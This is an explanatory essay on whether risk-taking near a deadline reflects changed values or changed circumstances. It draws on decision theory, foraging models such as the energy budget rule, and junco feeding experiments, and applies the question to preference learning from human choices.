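# Telling a change of values from a change of circumstances when people take more risk near a deadline

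## Two explanations for taking more risk near a deadline

People often take bigger gambles when a deadline is close and they are short of what they need. For example, a football team that is a goal down sends its goalkeeper forward for the last corner. Economists have studied this pattern in salespeople, and behavioural ecologists have studied a very similar one in foraging birds. Two things can produce it. A person's values may have changed, so that she now likes gambles she used to avoid, or her values may be the same and her circumstances may have made the gamble the best way to serve them. Anyone who infers what people want from their choices needs to know which explanation is right, and that now includes the designers of software that learns from its users' choices.

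Risk here means how much an option's outcome varies, so if two options have the same average outcome, the more variable one is riskier. A deadline is the last moment at which gains count, and the requirement is the amount a person must reach by then.

Suppose Ruth sells business software. She gets a $20,000 bonus if her sales for the quarter reach $1,000,000, and no bonus otherwise. Her ordinary commission is small enough to ignore. With a week to go, she has sold $940,000 and has time for one more deal. An existing customer will almost certainly renew for $30,000. Ruth thinks a new client has a one in four chance of signing for $120,000. Both options average $30,000 in sales. Ruth has pursued renewals for the past eleven weeks, but this week she pursues the new client.

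One explanation is that Ruth has come to like long shots, or no longer minds coming away with nothing. The other is that she still wants the bonus. The renewal would leave her at $970,000 with no bonus, while the new client gives her a one-in-four chance of getting it.

Research on sales pay lends the second explanation some support. Gaba and Kalra (1999), in *Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests*, concluded that sales staff may turn to high-risk prospects when the quota is high and to low-risk ones when it is low. On their account, a firm could reduce risk-taking by lowering the quota, which would change salespeople's circumstances but not their values. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, which cost the vendor 6 to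 8 percent of its revenue. A change in how much they liked giving discounts seems unlikely to explain a pattern that varied by quarter. These studies don't prove anything about Ruth, whose values may have changed as well.

### Utility and the shape of a curve

A utility function gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Utilities need not measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Ramsey and later von Neumann and Morgenstern devised them to represent preferences, which they took as basic.

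Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root. Heads then has a utility of 10 and tails 0, so the toss has an expected utility of 5. The toss pays $50 on average, but a sure $50 has a utility of about 7.07, so she takes the sure $50. She would take any sure sum above $25 over the toss, because the square root of 25 is 5. That $25 is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the toss.

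The shape of the curve explains this. Going from nothing to $50 adds 7.07 to her utility, and going from $50 to $100 adds only 2.93. If she stakes $50 on the toss she risks the big step to gain the small one, at even odds. Now let the curve bend the other way, so that utility is the square of the sum. Heads is worth 10,000, the toss has an expected utility of 5,000, and a sure $50 is worth only 2,500. The certainty equivalent rises to about $71, and this person gambles. The general result is Jensen's inequality. For a curve *u* that flattens as it rises (a concave one) and an uncertain payoff *X*,

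E[*u*(*X*)] ≤ *u*(E[*X*]),

where E stands for the average. For a curve that steepens (a convex one) the sign turns round. A person who prefers the less variable of two options with the same average is risk-averse, and one who prefers the more variable is risk-prone.

In everyday speech, "risk" means the chance of something bad, and that chance can fall as variability rises. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) illustrates this with a small bird that must gather enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. When the average return would leave it short, the bird does best with the more variable food source (ecologists call this the energy budget rule). This choice is risk-prone in the sense of variability, but it minimizes the bird's chance of dying. Similarly, Ruth's long shot is the more variable deal but is less likely to cost her the bonus.

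### Wanting an outcome and wanting a gamble

Ruth's contract can explain her choice even if her curve has not bent the other way. She was choosing between amounts of sales, which are not what she ultimately wants. The contract turns sales into money, and her pay jumps when sales reach $1,000,000. That jump can lead her to take the same risks as a convex curve would.

If the bonus has a utility of 1 and no bonus has a utility of 0, then at $940,000 the renewal has an expected utility of 0 and the new client 0.25, so she should choose the new client. This holds however concave her utility for money is, as long as she would rather have the $20,000 than not. At $980,000, with the same two deals on offer, the renewal secures the bonus and has a utility of 1, while the new client still has an expected utility of 0.25, so she should take the renewal. Her best choice changes even though her values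 are the same in both cases.

Her beliefs also matter. If she hears that the new client has signed with a competitor, she drops the long shot, but her values haven't changed. So a preference between gambles depends on three things: the person's utility function over final outcomes, her beliefs about what each option will bring, and her state. Her state is the circumstances of the choice, which here are mainly the resources she holds, the amount she still needs and the time left.

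Philosophers have established terms for this distinction. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* separates derived preferences from fundamental ones, and illustrates expected utility with a university applicant. Getting in after the effort of applying is worth 20 to her, wasting the effort is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. With a 40 percent chance of admission, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so she applies. With a 30 percent chance, the expected utility is −1, so she doesn't. Her preference between applying and not applying has reversed, although she values each outcome as she did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, similarly distinguishes preference changes that result from changes in belief from changes in a person's basic evaluations. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities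 may give up fluoride toothpaste while still wanting healthy teeth as much as before.

A preference change is a change in a person's utility function over final outcomes while her state is held constant. If her willingness to gamble varies with her state but that utility function stays the same, she has a state-dependent risk attitude.

The phrase "with the state held constant" matters here. In one version of decision theory, Strohmaier and Messerli also count a changed situation (new acts, new consequences) as fundamental change. That is harmless for many purposes, but it could make an approaching deadline a change of values by definition, and then we could not investigate whether values or circumstances had changed.

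Circumstances can also cause a genuine change of values. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. The news made her a different person, rather than giving her a reason to think that a person like her would enjoy parties less. A bad quarter could conceivably change Ruth in a similar way. Showing that the deadline set off the gambling therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the deadline could have changed either which option best served her old values or the values themselves.

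### The case for looking at circumstances first

The best-known argument for looking for a change of circumstances before a change of values comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They objected that explaining behaviour by a change of taste ends the inquiry, and called such assumptions "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". Any behaviour fits some change of taste, so an economist who assumes one has predicted nothing.

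For example, people who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Alfred Marshall had treated this as a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker assumed instead that the listener wants musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill. Listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation and the effective price of appreciation falls. She then consumes more of it, just as people buy more of anything that gets cheaper. They analysed heroin, advertising and fashion in a similar way. They did not analyse attitudes to risk, but remarked in passing that the literature on risk was one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions about tastes.

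Strohmaier and Messerli aren't persuaded that this works everywhere. A model with fixed preferences can fit the behaviour without being true, since many incompatible models will fit the same data. Heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin changed none of them. To keep tastes fixed, Stigler and Becker had to posit a stock of "euphoric capital" that the user runs down. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that such assumptions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

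That reply is strong against euphoric capital, which nobody can observe. It is much less strong against Ruth's quota, because her sales to date, the target and the days left are all on record, and explaining her gambling by them requires very little invention. For behaviour near deadlines, then, Stigler and Becker's advice seems sound as a way to order the search, starting with circumstances that can be checked and turning to changed values if those fail. It is much weaker as a claim that values never change, and Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof".

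### When hunger changes what food is worth

It is not always clear whether a person's values or circumstances have changed. *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, by Lang and van der Torre, gives two clear cases and one unclear one. In the first, a man wants a walk until it starts to rain. He always preferred a dry walk to staying in, and staying in to a wet walk, so only the weather has changed. In the second, a man tires of his favourite mustard and comes to like another brand better, so his taste has changed. In the unclear case, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars, and then cares most about quality. Lang and van der Torre say this can be classed as a change in the world or a change in Alice, depending on whether the person modelling her counts her as part of the world.

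Hunger is an even harder case. A hungry person will pay more for a meal. This may be partly because the meal does more for her survival, which doesn't involve a change in her final values. But the meal may also be better to eat when she is hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry leans towards treating such bodily changes as closely connected with changes of preference.

Economists handle such cases with state-dependent utility, which assigns a number to each pair of a prize and a state instead of to the prize alone. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use the example of a football fan who must choose between the stadium and the television without knowing whether it will rain. The value of a stadium seat depends on the weather, but the table that lists its value in both sunshine and rain can stay the same all season. Similarly, "a meal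 when starving" and "a meal when full" are two entries in one unchanging table.

State-dependent utility is easy to confuse with a state-dependent risk attitude, but a person can have the first without the second. Suppose hunger only doubles the utility of every amount of food. In the coin-toss example, with food in place of dollars, the toss now has an expected utility of 10 instead of 5, but 25 units for certain also have a utility of 10, so the certainty equivalent is still 25. This kind of hunger makes a person willing to give up more money or comfort for food. Her choices between gambles over food would change only if hunger also changed the shape of her utility curve.

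Karni and Schmeidler report Kenneth Arrow's claim that, once utility may depend on the state, we cannot uniquely separate tastes from beliefs using observed choices. A fan who gives little weight to what happens in the rain may think rain is unlikely, or may not care much about anything on a wet day. To separate the two, Karni and Schmeidler propose also asking people to compare outcomes across states, such as the stadium in rain and the sofa in sunshine. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice.

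If the table can have a separate column for every date, it can fit any behaviour, and nothing would ever count as a change of values. A workable rule is to list the relevant circumstances in advance, and to say that a person's values have changed only when they rank the same outcomes differently in the same circumstances. Under this rule, ordinary hunger counts as a circumstance if it was on the list.

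Whether we call hunger a change of circumstances or a change of values hardly matters for predicting the next choice, since a fixed table with a column for hunger and a set of values that changes with hunger give the same forecast. It matters more for what happens afterwards. If hunger is a circumstance, the person's old valuations should return with the next meal and a record of them is still worth keeping, but if her values have changed, that record misdescribes her. The label also bears on whose judgement should govern, though calling hunger a circumstance doesn't settle that. Someone who stocks a friend's kitchen for the month still has to decide how much weight to give to what the friend wants when hungry.

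### Learning what people want from what they choose

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from choices, comparisons or demonstrations. In a common form, a program gives each option a score based on a long list of choices between pairs of options. It assumes that the person usually picks the option with the higher score, and does so more reliably when the gap is wider. Typically, it sets the probability of choosing A over B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. It then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers of chat assistants use this method when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the responses. Economists have long inferred preference orderings from observed choices. The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out, is that choices reflect beliefs as well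 as wants, and in Ruth's case they also reflect the state.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour over a sequence of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions, and searches for the behaviour that earns the largest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it. Ruth's record might list, for each week, her sales so far, the days left and the deal she pursued. If the model's description of her state includes the gap to the quota and the days left, a single reward for reaching the quota by the last day can explain both her careful weeks and her reckless one. Without those two details, Ruth appears to face the same pair of deals and choose differently, and the model can account for the difference only through the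 reward function or random error.

A learner can therefore go wrong in two ways. The first is to record a change of values that did not happen. A system that watches Ruth's last week and concludes that she now enjoys long shots will keep offering them in the first week of the next quarter, when her sales are back at zero and there is plenty of time for safe deals. Haste, a passing mood or the method used to measure attitudes to risk can lead to the same mistake. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students choose among gambles, practise for 24 unpaid rounds with real dice, and choose again, using four ways of measuring their attitude to risk. Paired tests showed no systematic change under three of the methods and a borderline shift towards riskier choices under the fourth. Participants who made mistakes while practising with the more complicated tasks were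 more likely to come out as more risk-averse at the end, which looks more like trouble with the task than a new attitude to risk.

The opposite error is to miss a real change in values. Suppose Ruth has come to enjoy pursuing long shots, but the system has learned about quotas and attributes her risk-taking to her quota. The next quarter, she is comfortably ahead of her target with a week to go, and she pursues a long shot anyway. That should count as evidence that her values have changed. But if the system can assume circumstances it cannot see, such as a private target or a rival she wants to beat, it can explain this choice away too and keep serving the values she used to have.

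## Working out what fixed values predict

To tell whether Ruth's values have changed, we need to know what her old values would have led her to do in her last week. Behavioural ecologists have worked out this kind of prediction in most detail for a small bird that must gather enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. In the simplest model, the bird values only surviving the night. Its values stay the same all day, so any change in its willingness to gamble must come from its circumstances.

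### The energy budget rule

David Stephens derived the energy budget rule in 1981. Suppose the bird has reserves *x*₀ and needs *x*ₛ by dusk, which is τ hours away. It can feed at either of two sites. Both yield *g* units an hour on average, but they differ in σ, the spread (standard deviation) of an hour's gain.

If the bird stays at one site until dusk, its final reserves are its present reserves plus the sum of many small, independent gains, so they roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Their average is *x*₀ + *g*τ. The variances of independent gains add up, so the variance at dusk is σ²τ and the overall spread is σ√τ. The bird survives if its place on this bell curve is above *x*ₛ, which happens with probability

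P(survival) = Φ((*x*₀ + *g*τ − *x*ₛ) / (σ√τ)).

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normal variable with average 0 and spread 1 falls below *z*.

The top of the fraction is the surplus the bird expects to have at dusk. If it is positive, a smaller spread makes the fraction larger and survival more likely. If it is negative, a larger spread brings the fraction closer to zero, which also makes survival more likely. So the bird should be risk-averse when its expected reserves exceed the requirement and risk-prone when they fall short.

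Suppose the overall spread is 1 at the steadier site and 4 at the more variable one. A bird that expects to end the day 2 units below the requirement has a 0.02 chance of surviving at the steadier site and a 0.31 chance at the variable one. If it expects to end 2 units above, the chances are 0.98 and 0.69. Ruth's last week resembles the first case, since either deal would on average leave her short of her quota.

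The formula also covers sites with different averages. Suppose the bird needs 5 more units, and that until dusk one site would yield 3 on average with a spread of 1, and the other 2 with a spread of 4. The bird's chance of getting enough is 0.02 at the first site and 0.23 at the second, so it should choose the second despite the lower average. A bird with a surplus may also do well to accept a lower average. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, describe a model in which a bird that is well supplied near dusk should eat poor prey as well as good, because this makes its intake less variable, though lower on average.

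In nature the average and the variance may be linked. A worked example in *Optimal foraging* (Stephens and Charnov, 1982) suggests that, because of such links, a bird that maximizes its energy and a bird that minimizes its chance of starving may make similar choices. Their choices would then reveal little about which aim they had.

Variance also doesn't fully describe a gamble. Suppose a long shot pays +2 one time in five and −0.5 otherwise, while a near-sure thing pays −2 one time in five and +0.5 otherwise. Both average zero and have a variance of 1. A bird that needs 1 more unit can get it only from the long shot. If it needs only half a unit, the near-sure thing is better, because it has a 0.8 chance of providing that much and the long shot has a 0.2 chance. If the bird has 1 unit to spare, it should choose the long shot, where it can lose at most half a unit. McNamara and Houston report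 the same pattern from more general models.

### Choosing again each round

Stephens's bird picks a site once and stays there, but salespeople and most foragers can switch. A small game shows the difference this makes. A player has a fixed number of rounds to reach a target. In each round she chooses either a safe option, which gives 1 point, or a risky one, which gives 2 points or nothing with equal chance. Only reaching the target counts, so near misses and extra points are worth nothing.

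We can solve the game by backward induction, which means finding the best choice in the last round and then working back. With one round left, a player who is 1 point short should play safe, because this reaches the target for certain and the gamble works only half the time. A player who is 2 points short should gamble, because playing safe would leave her 1 point short.

With two rounds left, a player who is 2 points short can reach the target for certain by playing safe twice. If she gambles, she has a 0.5 chance of finishing at once. Otherwise she is still 2 points short with one round left, where her chance is 0.5, so gambling gives her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In general, let *V*(*d*, *n*) be her best chance of success when she is *d* points short with *n* rounds left. Then

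*V*(*d*, *n*) = max{*V*(*d* − 1, *n* − 1), ½*V*(*d* − 2, *n* − 1) + ½*V*(*d*, *n* − 1)}.

The term before the comma is her chance if she plays safe now, and the term after it is her chance if she gambles. Each table cell gives these two chances in that order, followed by the better choice.

| Points short | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0.5, safe | 1 / 1, either | 1 / 1, either |
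| 2 | 0 / 0.5, risky | 1 / 0.75, safe | 1 / 1, either |
| 3 | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0.5 / 0.5, either | 1 / 0.75, safe |
| 4 | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0 / 0.25, risky | 0.5 / 0.625, risky |
| 5 | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0.25 / 0.25, either |
| 6 | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0 / 0, out of reach | 0 / 0.125, risky |

The table agrees with Stephens's rule. Both options average 1 point a round, so the player expects to fall short when she needs more points than she has rounds left. In those cells the risky option is at least as good as the safe one, and in the others the safe option is at least as good. The row for 2 points short shows the deadline effect. She should play safe with two rounds left and gamble with one, although her score, her options and her wish to reach the target are the same.

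The ties have two causes. A player who needs fewer points than she has rounds left can lose a gamble and still get the points she needs, so gambling does her no harm. A player who needs 3 points in two rounds has to win one gamble, and it doesn't matter whether she takes it now or in the next round. McNamara and Houston found periodic patterns in models that count time and food in whole units, and they treat the patterns as artefacts that disappear when the gambles are smaller.

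A player who starts 4 points short with three rounds left should gamble. If she plays safe, she'll be 3 short with two rounds left and will have to win a gamble, so her chance of success is 0.5. If she gambles and wins, she'll be 2 short with two rounds left and can finish with two safe choices. If she gambles and loses, she'll still be 4 short and will have to win both remaining gambles, for a chance of 0.25. Gambling now gives her an overall chance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

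If she wins her first gamble, she makes two cautious choices. If she loses it, she gambles again and, if she wins that second gamble, gambles a third time. She follows the same plan in both cases, and her choices differ because of her luck in the first round. Someone who saw only the choices might think they came from two different people, one fairly cautious and one who loves to gamble.

Under the plan, she never has a reason to abandon the risky option after a loss. If she was behind when she gambled, losing puts her further behind with less time left. A win can bring her back on schedule, and then she should switch to the safe option. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, emphasize this prediction because many animals and people do the opposite, staying with an option that has just succeeded and leaving one that has just failed.

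If a bird can switch sites at any moment, the rule can be drawn as the line *x* + *g*τ = *x*ₛ on a graph of reserves against time, where *x* is the bird's current reserves. The bird should use the steadier site when its reserves are above the line and the more variable site when they are below it. *Optimal Control of the Diffusion Coefficient of a Simple Diffusion Process* (McNamara, 1983) gives the conditions on the final payoff under which this all-or-nothing switching is best.

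Being able to switch between the safer and riskier options raises the chance of success considerably. In the game, a player who is 4 short with three rounds left has a 0.625 chance if she can switch, 0.5 if she must gamble every round, and none if she must play safe every round. A bird that starts exactly on the line and must stay at one site survives with probability 0.5. McNamara and Houston give the probability for a bird that can switch as σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₁ is the spread at the steadier site and σ₂ the spread at the more variable one. With spreads of 1 and 4, this is 0.8. A bird that can switch leaves positions below the line quickly and positions above it slowly, so it is more likely to be above the line at dusk.

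All of this depends on the target. If every point were worth the same to the player, safe and risky would be equally good in every cell of the table. In *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) simulated players who repeatedly chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble, and who needed 850, 1,000 or 1,150 points in 60 trials to survive. To have the best chance of survival, players had to be more risk-prone as the requirement rose and as the gambles on offer got worse. When the goal was instead to maximise the average score, being neutral towards risk was always best.

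### From a step to an S-curve

At dusk, the value of reserves to Stephens's bird is a step function, with reserves below the requirement worth nothing and all reserves above it equally valuable. Before dusk, the value follows a smooth S-shaped curve, because a bird below the requirement still has some chance of reaching it, and a bird above it may still fall below through bad luck.

Suppose a bird needs 10 units by dusk and feeds at a site that yields 1 unit an hour on average, with a spread of 1. By Stephens's formula, a bird with 8 units has a 0.84 chance of surviving when dusk is four hours away, a 0.16 chance when it is one hour away, and no chance at dusk. The middle of the S, where the chance is 0.5, is at 6 units with four hours left and 9 units with one hour left. A bird whose reserves stay at 8 is therefore on the upper part of the curve in the afternoon and on the lower part near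 dusk.

The upper part of the S is concave and the lower part is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the bird should refuse fair gambles on the upper part and accept them on the lower. Suppose the bird can take an even chance of gaining or losing 1 unit. With four hours left, a win would raise its chance of survival to 0.93 and a loss would lower it to 0.69. The average is 0.81, less than the 0.84 it has without gambling, so it should refuse. With one hour left, a win would raise its chance to 0.50 and a loss would lower it to 0.02. The average is 0.26, more than the 0.16 it has without gambling, so it should accept.

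The bird's utility function over final outcomes is the same step function throughout, and the S-curve follows from that function, the rate of gain and the time left. An observer who tried to fit a single utility curve to the bird's reserves would find a concave curve in the afternoon and a convex one near dusk. This would look like a change of values to an observer who knew nothing about dusk.

Researchers have found S-shaped utility curves in experiments, including one for sugary liquid in monkeys, and usually attribute them to the limits of neurons. Houston and Rosenström suggest that an energy requirement could also produce the monkeys' curve. Researchers therefore can't tell from the shape of a fitted curve whether it describes basic tastes or a hidden requirement.

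### The gradual rule and the dispute over it

Stephens's rule identifies the better option but not how much better it is. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, propose a "gradual" budget rule to fill this gap. They measure the pressure towards risk by the difference in survival between a variable option and a constant one with the same average:

Δ*f* = P(survival with the variable option) − P(survival with the constant option).

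A positive Δ*f* favours risk-proneness and a negative one favours risk-aversion. In one of their examples, the requirement is 1 and the variable option has a spread of 0.33. If the animal expects to end with 1.1 units, choosing the variable option lowers its probability of survival by about 0.38. The reduction is about 0.07 at 1.5 units and less than 0.0001 at 2.3. The difference between the options also shrinks as the animal falls further below the requirement, because an animal that is far short will probably starve whichever option it takes.

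Lim and colleagues conclude that natural selection will make animals follow the rule only when they are near the requirement. An animal far from the requirement may be risk-averse, risk-prone or indifferent without losing much, and other considerations may decide its choice. They therefore object to counting every departure from the rule as evidence against it, as some reviews of the experiments have done.

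The arithmetic is correct and also applies to people. Someone who is almost certain to reach her target can act on a slight preference for long shots while barely lowering her chance of reaching it. But the argument also makes the rule harder to refute, because a researcher can explain away a contrary result by claiming that the animal was far from its requirement. To prevent this, the researcher has to calculate Δ*f* before looking at the animal's choices.

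McNamara and Houston describe another reason selection may be weak. The pressure on a behaviour depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often the animal is in a position to make it. Near dusk, a bird below the line can do much worse by choosing the steadier option, but few birds are ever in that position. In one model, birds that always chose the steadier option died only slightly more often than birds that followed the best plan, while birds that always chose the more variable option died much more often. Selection would then strongly favour caution but only weakly favour well-timed risk-taking.

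Houston and Rosenström dispute a narrower claim by Lim and colleagues, that the budget rule leaves the Arrow–Pratt index, a standard measure of risk aversion in economics, undefined. The index is −*u*″/*u*′, the curvature of the utility function divided by its slope, with the sign reversed. Lim and colleagues argue that a step is flat on both sides, so both quantities are zero. Houston and Rosenström reply that the relevant curve is the one at the time of the decision, when the bird still has time to forage and the curve is a smooth S.

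The reply is right for a bird that chooses a little at a time. But Stephens's original bird makes one choice that lasts until dusk, so its gamble should be judged by the step, and in that case Lim and colleagues have a point. The disagreement matters little, because the case for a gradual rule doesn't depend on the index, which can't replace Δ*f* even on the smooth curve. There the index equals (*x* + *g*τ − *x*ₛ)/(σ²τ), which is positive above the line and negative below it, as the rule requires. But it gets larger in size as the bird moves away from the line, while the difference in survival gets smaller.

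### When the forager can run out at any moment

So far the bird could die only at night. Suppose instead that it dies as soon as its reserves reach zero, and that it has no deadline. In each period its reserves rise by one unit with probability *p*, fall by one unit with probability *q*, and otherwise stay the same. Food is good enough that *p* exceeds *q*.

Let *r* be the chance that the bird's reserves ever fall one unit below their present level. They may fall at once, stay the same, in which case the chance is still *r*, or rise, in which case they must later fall by two units. So *r* = *q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*r* + *pr*², and the solution that applies here is *r* = *q*/*p*. A bird with *x* units starves only if this one-unit fall happens *x* times, which has probability (*q*/*p*)ˣ.

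A steady option with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1 and a variable one with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4 both gain 0.1 units per period on average. With 3 units left, the bird eventually starves with probability 0.125 on the steady option and 0.512 on the variable one. With 1 unit left, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. The steady option is better at every level of reserves, and McNamara and Houston cite a proof that no plan for switching between such options does better than always choosing the steady one. The bird has no deadline here, and the main danger is running out of reserves before its average gain can build them up.

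Interruptions complicate this. Bad weather or a predator may stop the bird feeding for a while, and it then needs enough reserves to last until it can feed again. In one model that McNamara and Houston describe, the bird should play safe when its reserves are very low, gamble when they are somewhat higher, and play safe again when they are high. The bird could starve at any moment when its reserves are very low, but once they are somewhat higher, the main danger is an interruption that lasts longer than they do.

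If a bird can starve by day as well as at night, a similar pattern appears near dusk. A bird with very low reserves should play safe, because it might not live until dusk. One with somewhat more should gamble to get through the night, and one with plenty should play safe. Ruth's case would change in the same way if her firm dismissed anyone who went a week without a sale. Choosing the new client, who will probably turn her down, would then mean risking her job for the bonus.

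The results above assume that the bird gains on average. *Controlling a process to a goal in finite time* (1989) deals with a gambler who must reach a target by a fixed time in games such as roulette, where the average bet loses money. Her best strategy is bold play, staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. She can go broke at any moment, but cautious betting would only lose her money more slowly.

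An intermediate case is a bird that loses energy on average, can store only a limited amount, and has to survive as long as possible. McNamara and Houston report that it should play safe when its reserves are high but may need to gamble when they are low. In one of their examples, about 28 birds in 10,000 die per period if they have only a low-variance option, and about 38 if they have only a high-variance one. When they can switch between the two as their reserves change, about 15 die.

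### More than one night, and more than survival

A bird usually has to survive more than one night. If its reserves at dusk are just above the requirement, it will reach dawn with almost nothing left for the next day. As the number of days ahead grows, the value of reserves at dusk changes from a step into a curve that rises more and more slowly. McNamara and Houston find that if food is good enough on average, the risk-prone region shrinks to a wedge near dusk, and near dawn the bird should play safe whatever its reserves. A salesperson who could carry surplus sales into the next quarter would likewise have more reason to care how far above the quota she finished.

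A second threshold can make a moderate amount of risk the best choice. Houston and Rosenström consider an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to reproduce. Suppose survival takes 10 units and is worth 5, and reproduction takes 14 units and is worth a further 2. Three options average 12 units. A sure 12 gives the animal survival, worth 5. An even chance of 10 or 14 always gives it survival and half the time reproduction too, worth 6 on average. An even chance of 8 or 16 kills it half the time, so it is worth only 3.5. The animal does best with the second option, which has intermediate variance, so a learner that described it as simply risk-averse or risk-prone would predict some of its choices wrongly.

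Lim and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an animal might gamble when it expects to survive comfortably. They set the threshold for survival at 1 unit and for reproduction at 3, and give the two equal weight. If the animal expects 2.9 units, a spread of 1 raises its overall chance of success by about 0.2, because it hardly threatens survival and makes reproduction possible. If the animal expects 1.1 units, the same spread lowers that chance by about 0.2. A second bonus at a higher sales figure could likewise lead Ruth to take risks after she had secured the first.

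Animals also die of predation, disease and accidents whatever they choose to eat, which ecologists call background mortality. If an animal's only aim is to avoid starvation and every option carries the same background mortality, adding that mortality doesn't change the best plan. It can change the plan if the animal also uses food to reproduce. McNamara and Houston compare these cases using a model forager that dies when its reserves reach zero. When the model includes reproduction, the forager turns any food above an upper limit into offspring.

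| What the forager maximizes | Gains on average, low reserves | Gains on average, high reserves | Loses on average, low reserves | Loses on average, high reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term survival | averse | averse | can be prone | averse |
| Offspring, no background mortality | averse | averse | prone | prone |
| Offspring, with background mortality | averse | prone | prone | prone |

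When the forager gains on average and nothing else threatens it, it can wait, and it will have many offspring if it doesn't starve. Background mortality makes waiting more dangerous, because the animal may die before it reproduces. As Autzen explains, starvation is still the greater concern when reserves are low, but as they rise the other dangers matter more, and the animal should gamble to reach the upper limit sooner. The higher the background mortality, the lower the reserves at which it should start gambling. Here the better-off animal takes the risks, the reverse of the pattern in Stephens's model.

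### Why low reserves are not enough

A forager's rate of gain, the time left and the other ways it can fail can each reverse the prediction that it should take risks when it is far from its goal. People sometimes summarize this research more simply, as the claim that those in need take risks. In 2014 the psychologist Sandeep Mishra proposed a general principle of this kind, that decision-makers should be risk-prone when they are far from a desired goal, and argued that its simplicity makes it easy to test. Houston and Rosenström object that the models don't support this principle, which leaves out the other three factors.

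Even Stephens's rule does not imply it. Suppose two birds each need 8 units by dusk and gain 1 unit an hour on average. One has 2 units with ten hours left, so it will finish with 12 on average and should play safe. The other has 7 units with half an hour left, so it will finish with 7.5 on average and should gamble. In the target game, a player who is 3 points short with three rounds left should play safe, while one who is 2 points short with one round left should take the risk.

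To predict what someone who is behind would do if her values stayed the same, a system needs data on how fast she usually makes progress, how long she has left, whether a bad result would end her chances early, and whether she cares about anything besides the target. A system built on the assumption that everyone who is behind should gamble may misclassify a sensible choice to play safe as a change of values.

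## Testing the prediction on animals

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test of the budget rule's prediction in 1980. They kept yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, in aviaries with two feeding stations. One station always offered the same number of seeds, while the other offered a varying number with the same average. The researchers controlled each bird's energy budget, the food it could expect that day compared with the food it needed, by changing how long the bird went without food before the test and how quickly seeds arrived during it. Juncos that could expect enough food preferred the constant station, and those that could expect too little preferred the variable one. Two of the seven birds faced both conditions, and both switched preference.

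The team also fitted utility curves to the birds' choices, as De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues describe in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021). The curve was concave for birds with a surplus and convex for birds with a shortfall, matching the upper and lower parts of the S-curve that the rule implies.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the experiment with a related species. A 19-gram junco at 10°C ate about 765 millet seeds in a ten-hour day to keep its weight constant, 163 of them in the first hour and a half. Caraco then took the food away, when the bird still needed 602 seeds, and let it eat again at a fixed rate after one to four hours.

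In each test the bird learned what the two dishes held and then chose between them 25 times. One dish always held the same number of seeds, such as three. The other was equally likely to hold either of two numbers with the same average, such as none or six. Caraco recorded a preference if the bird chose one dish at least 18 times.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by the end of the day (602 needed) | Tests preferring constant | Tests with no clear preference | Tests preferring variable |
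|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Shortfall | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Two birds went through all three budgets, starting with a surplus, then a shortfall, then a balance. Offered a choice between three seeds and an even chance of none or six, one bird took the sure three 22 times out of 25 with a surplus, 3 times with a shortfall and all 25 times with a balance. The other bird took them 20, 3 and 18 times. If the shortfall had lastingly changed what the birds wanted, they would have kept gambling when the food supply improved, so their circumstances are the better explanation.

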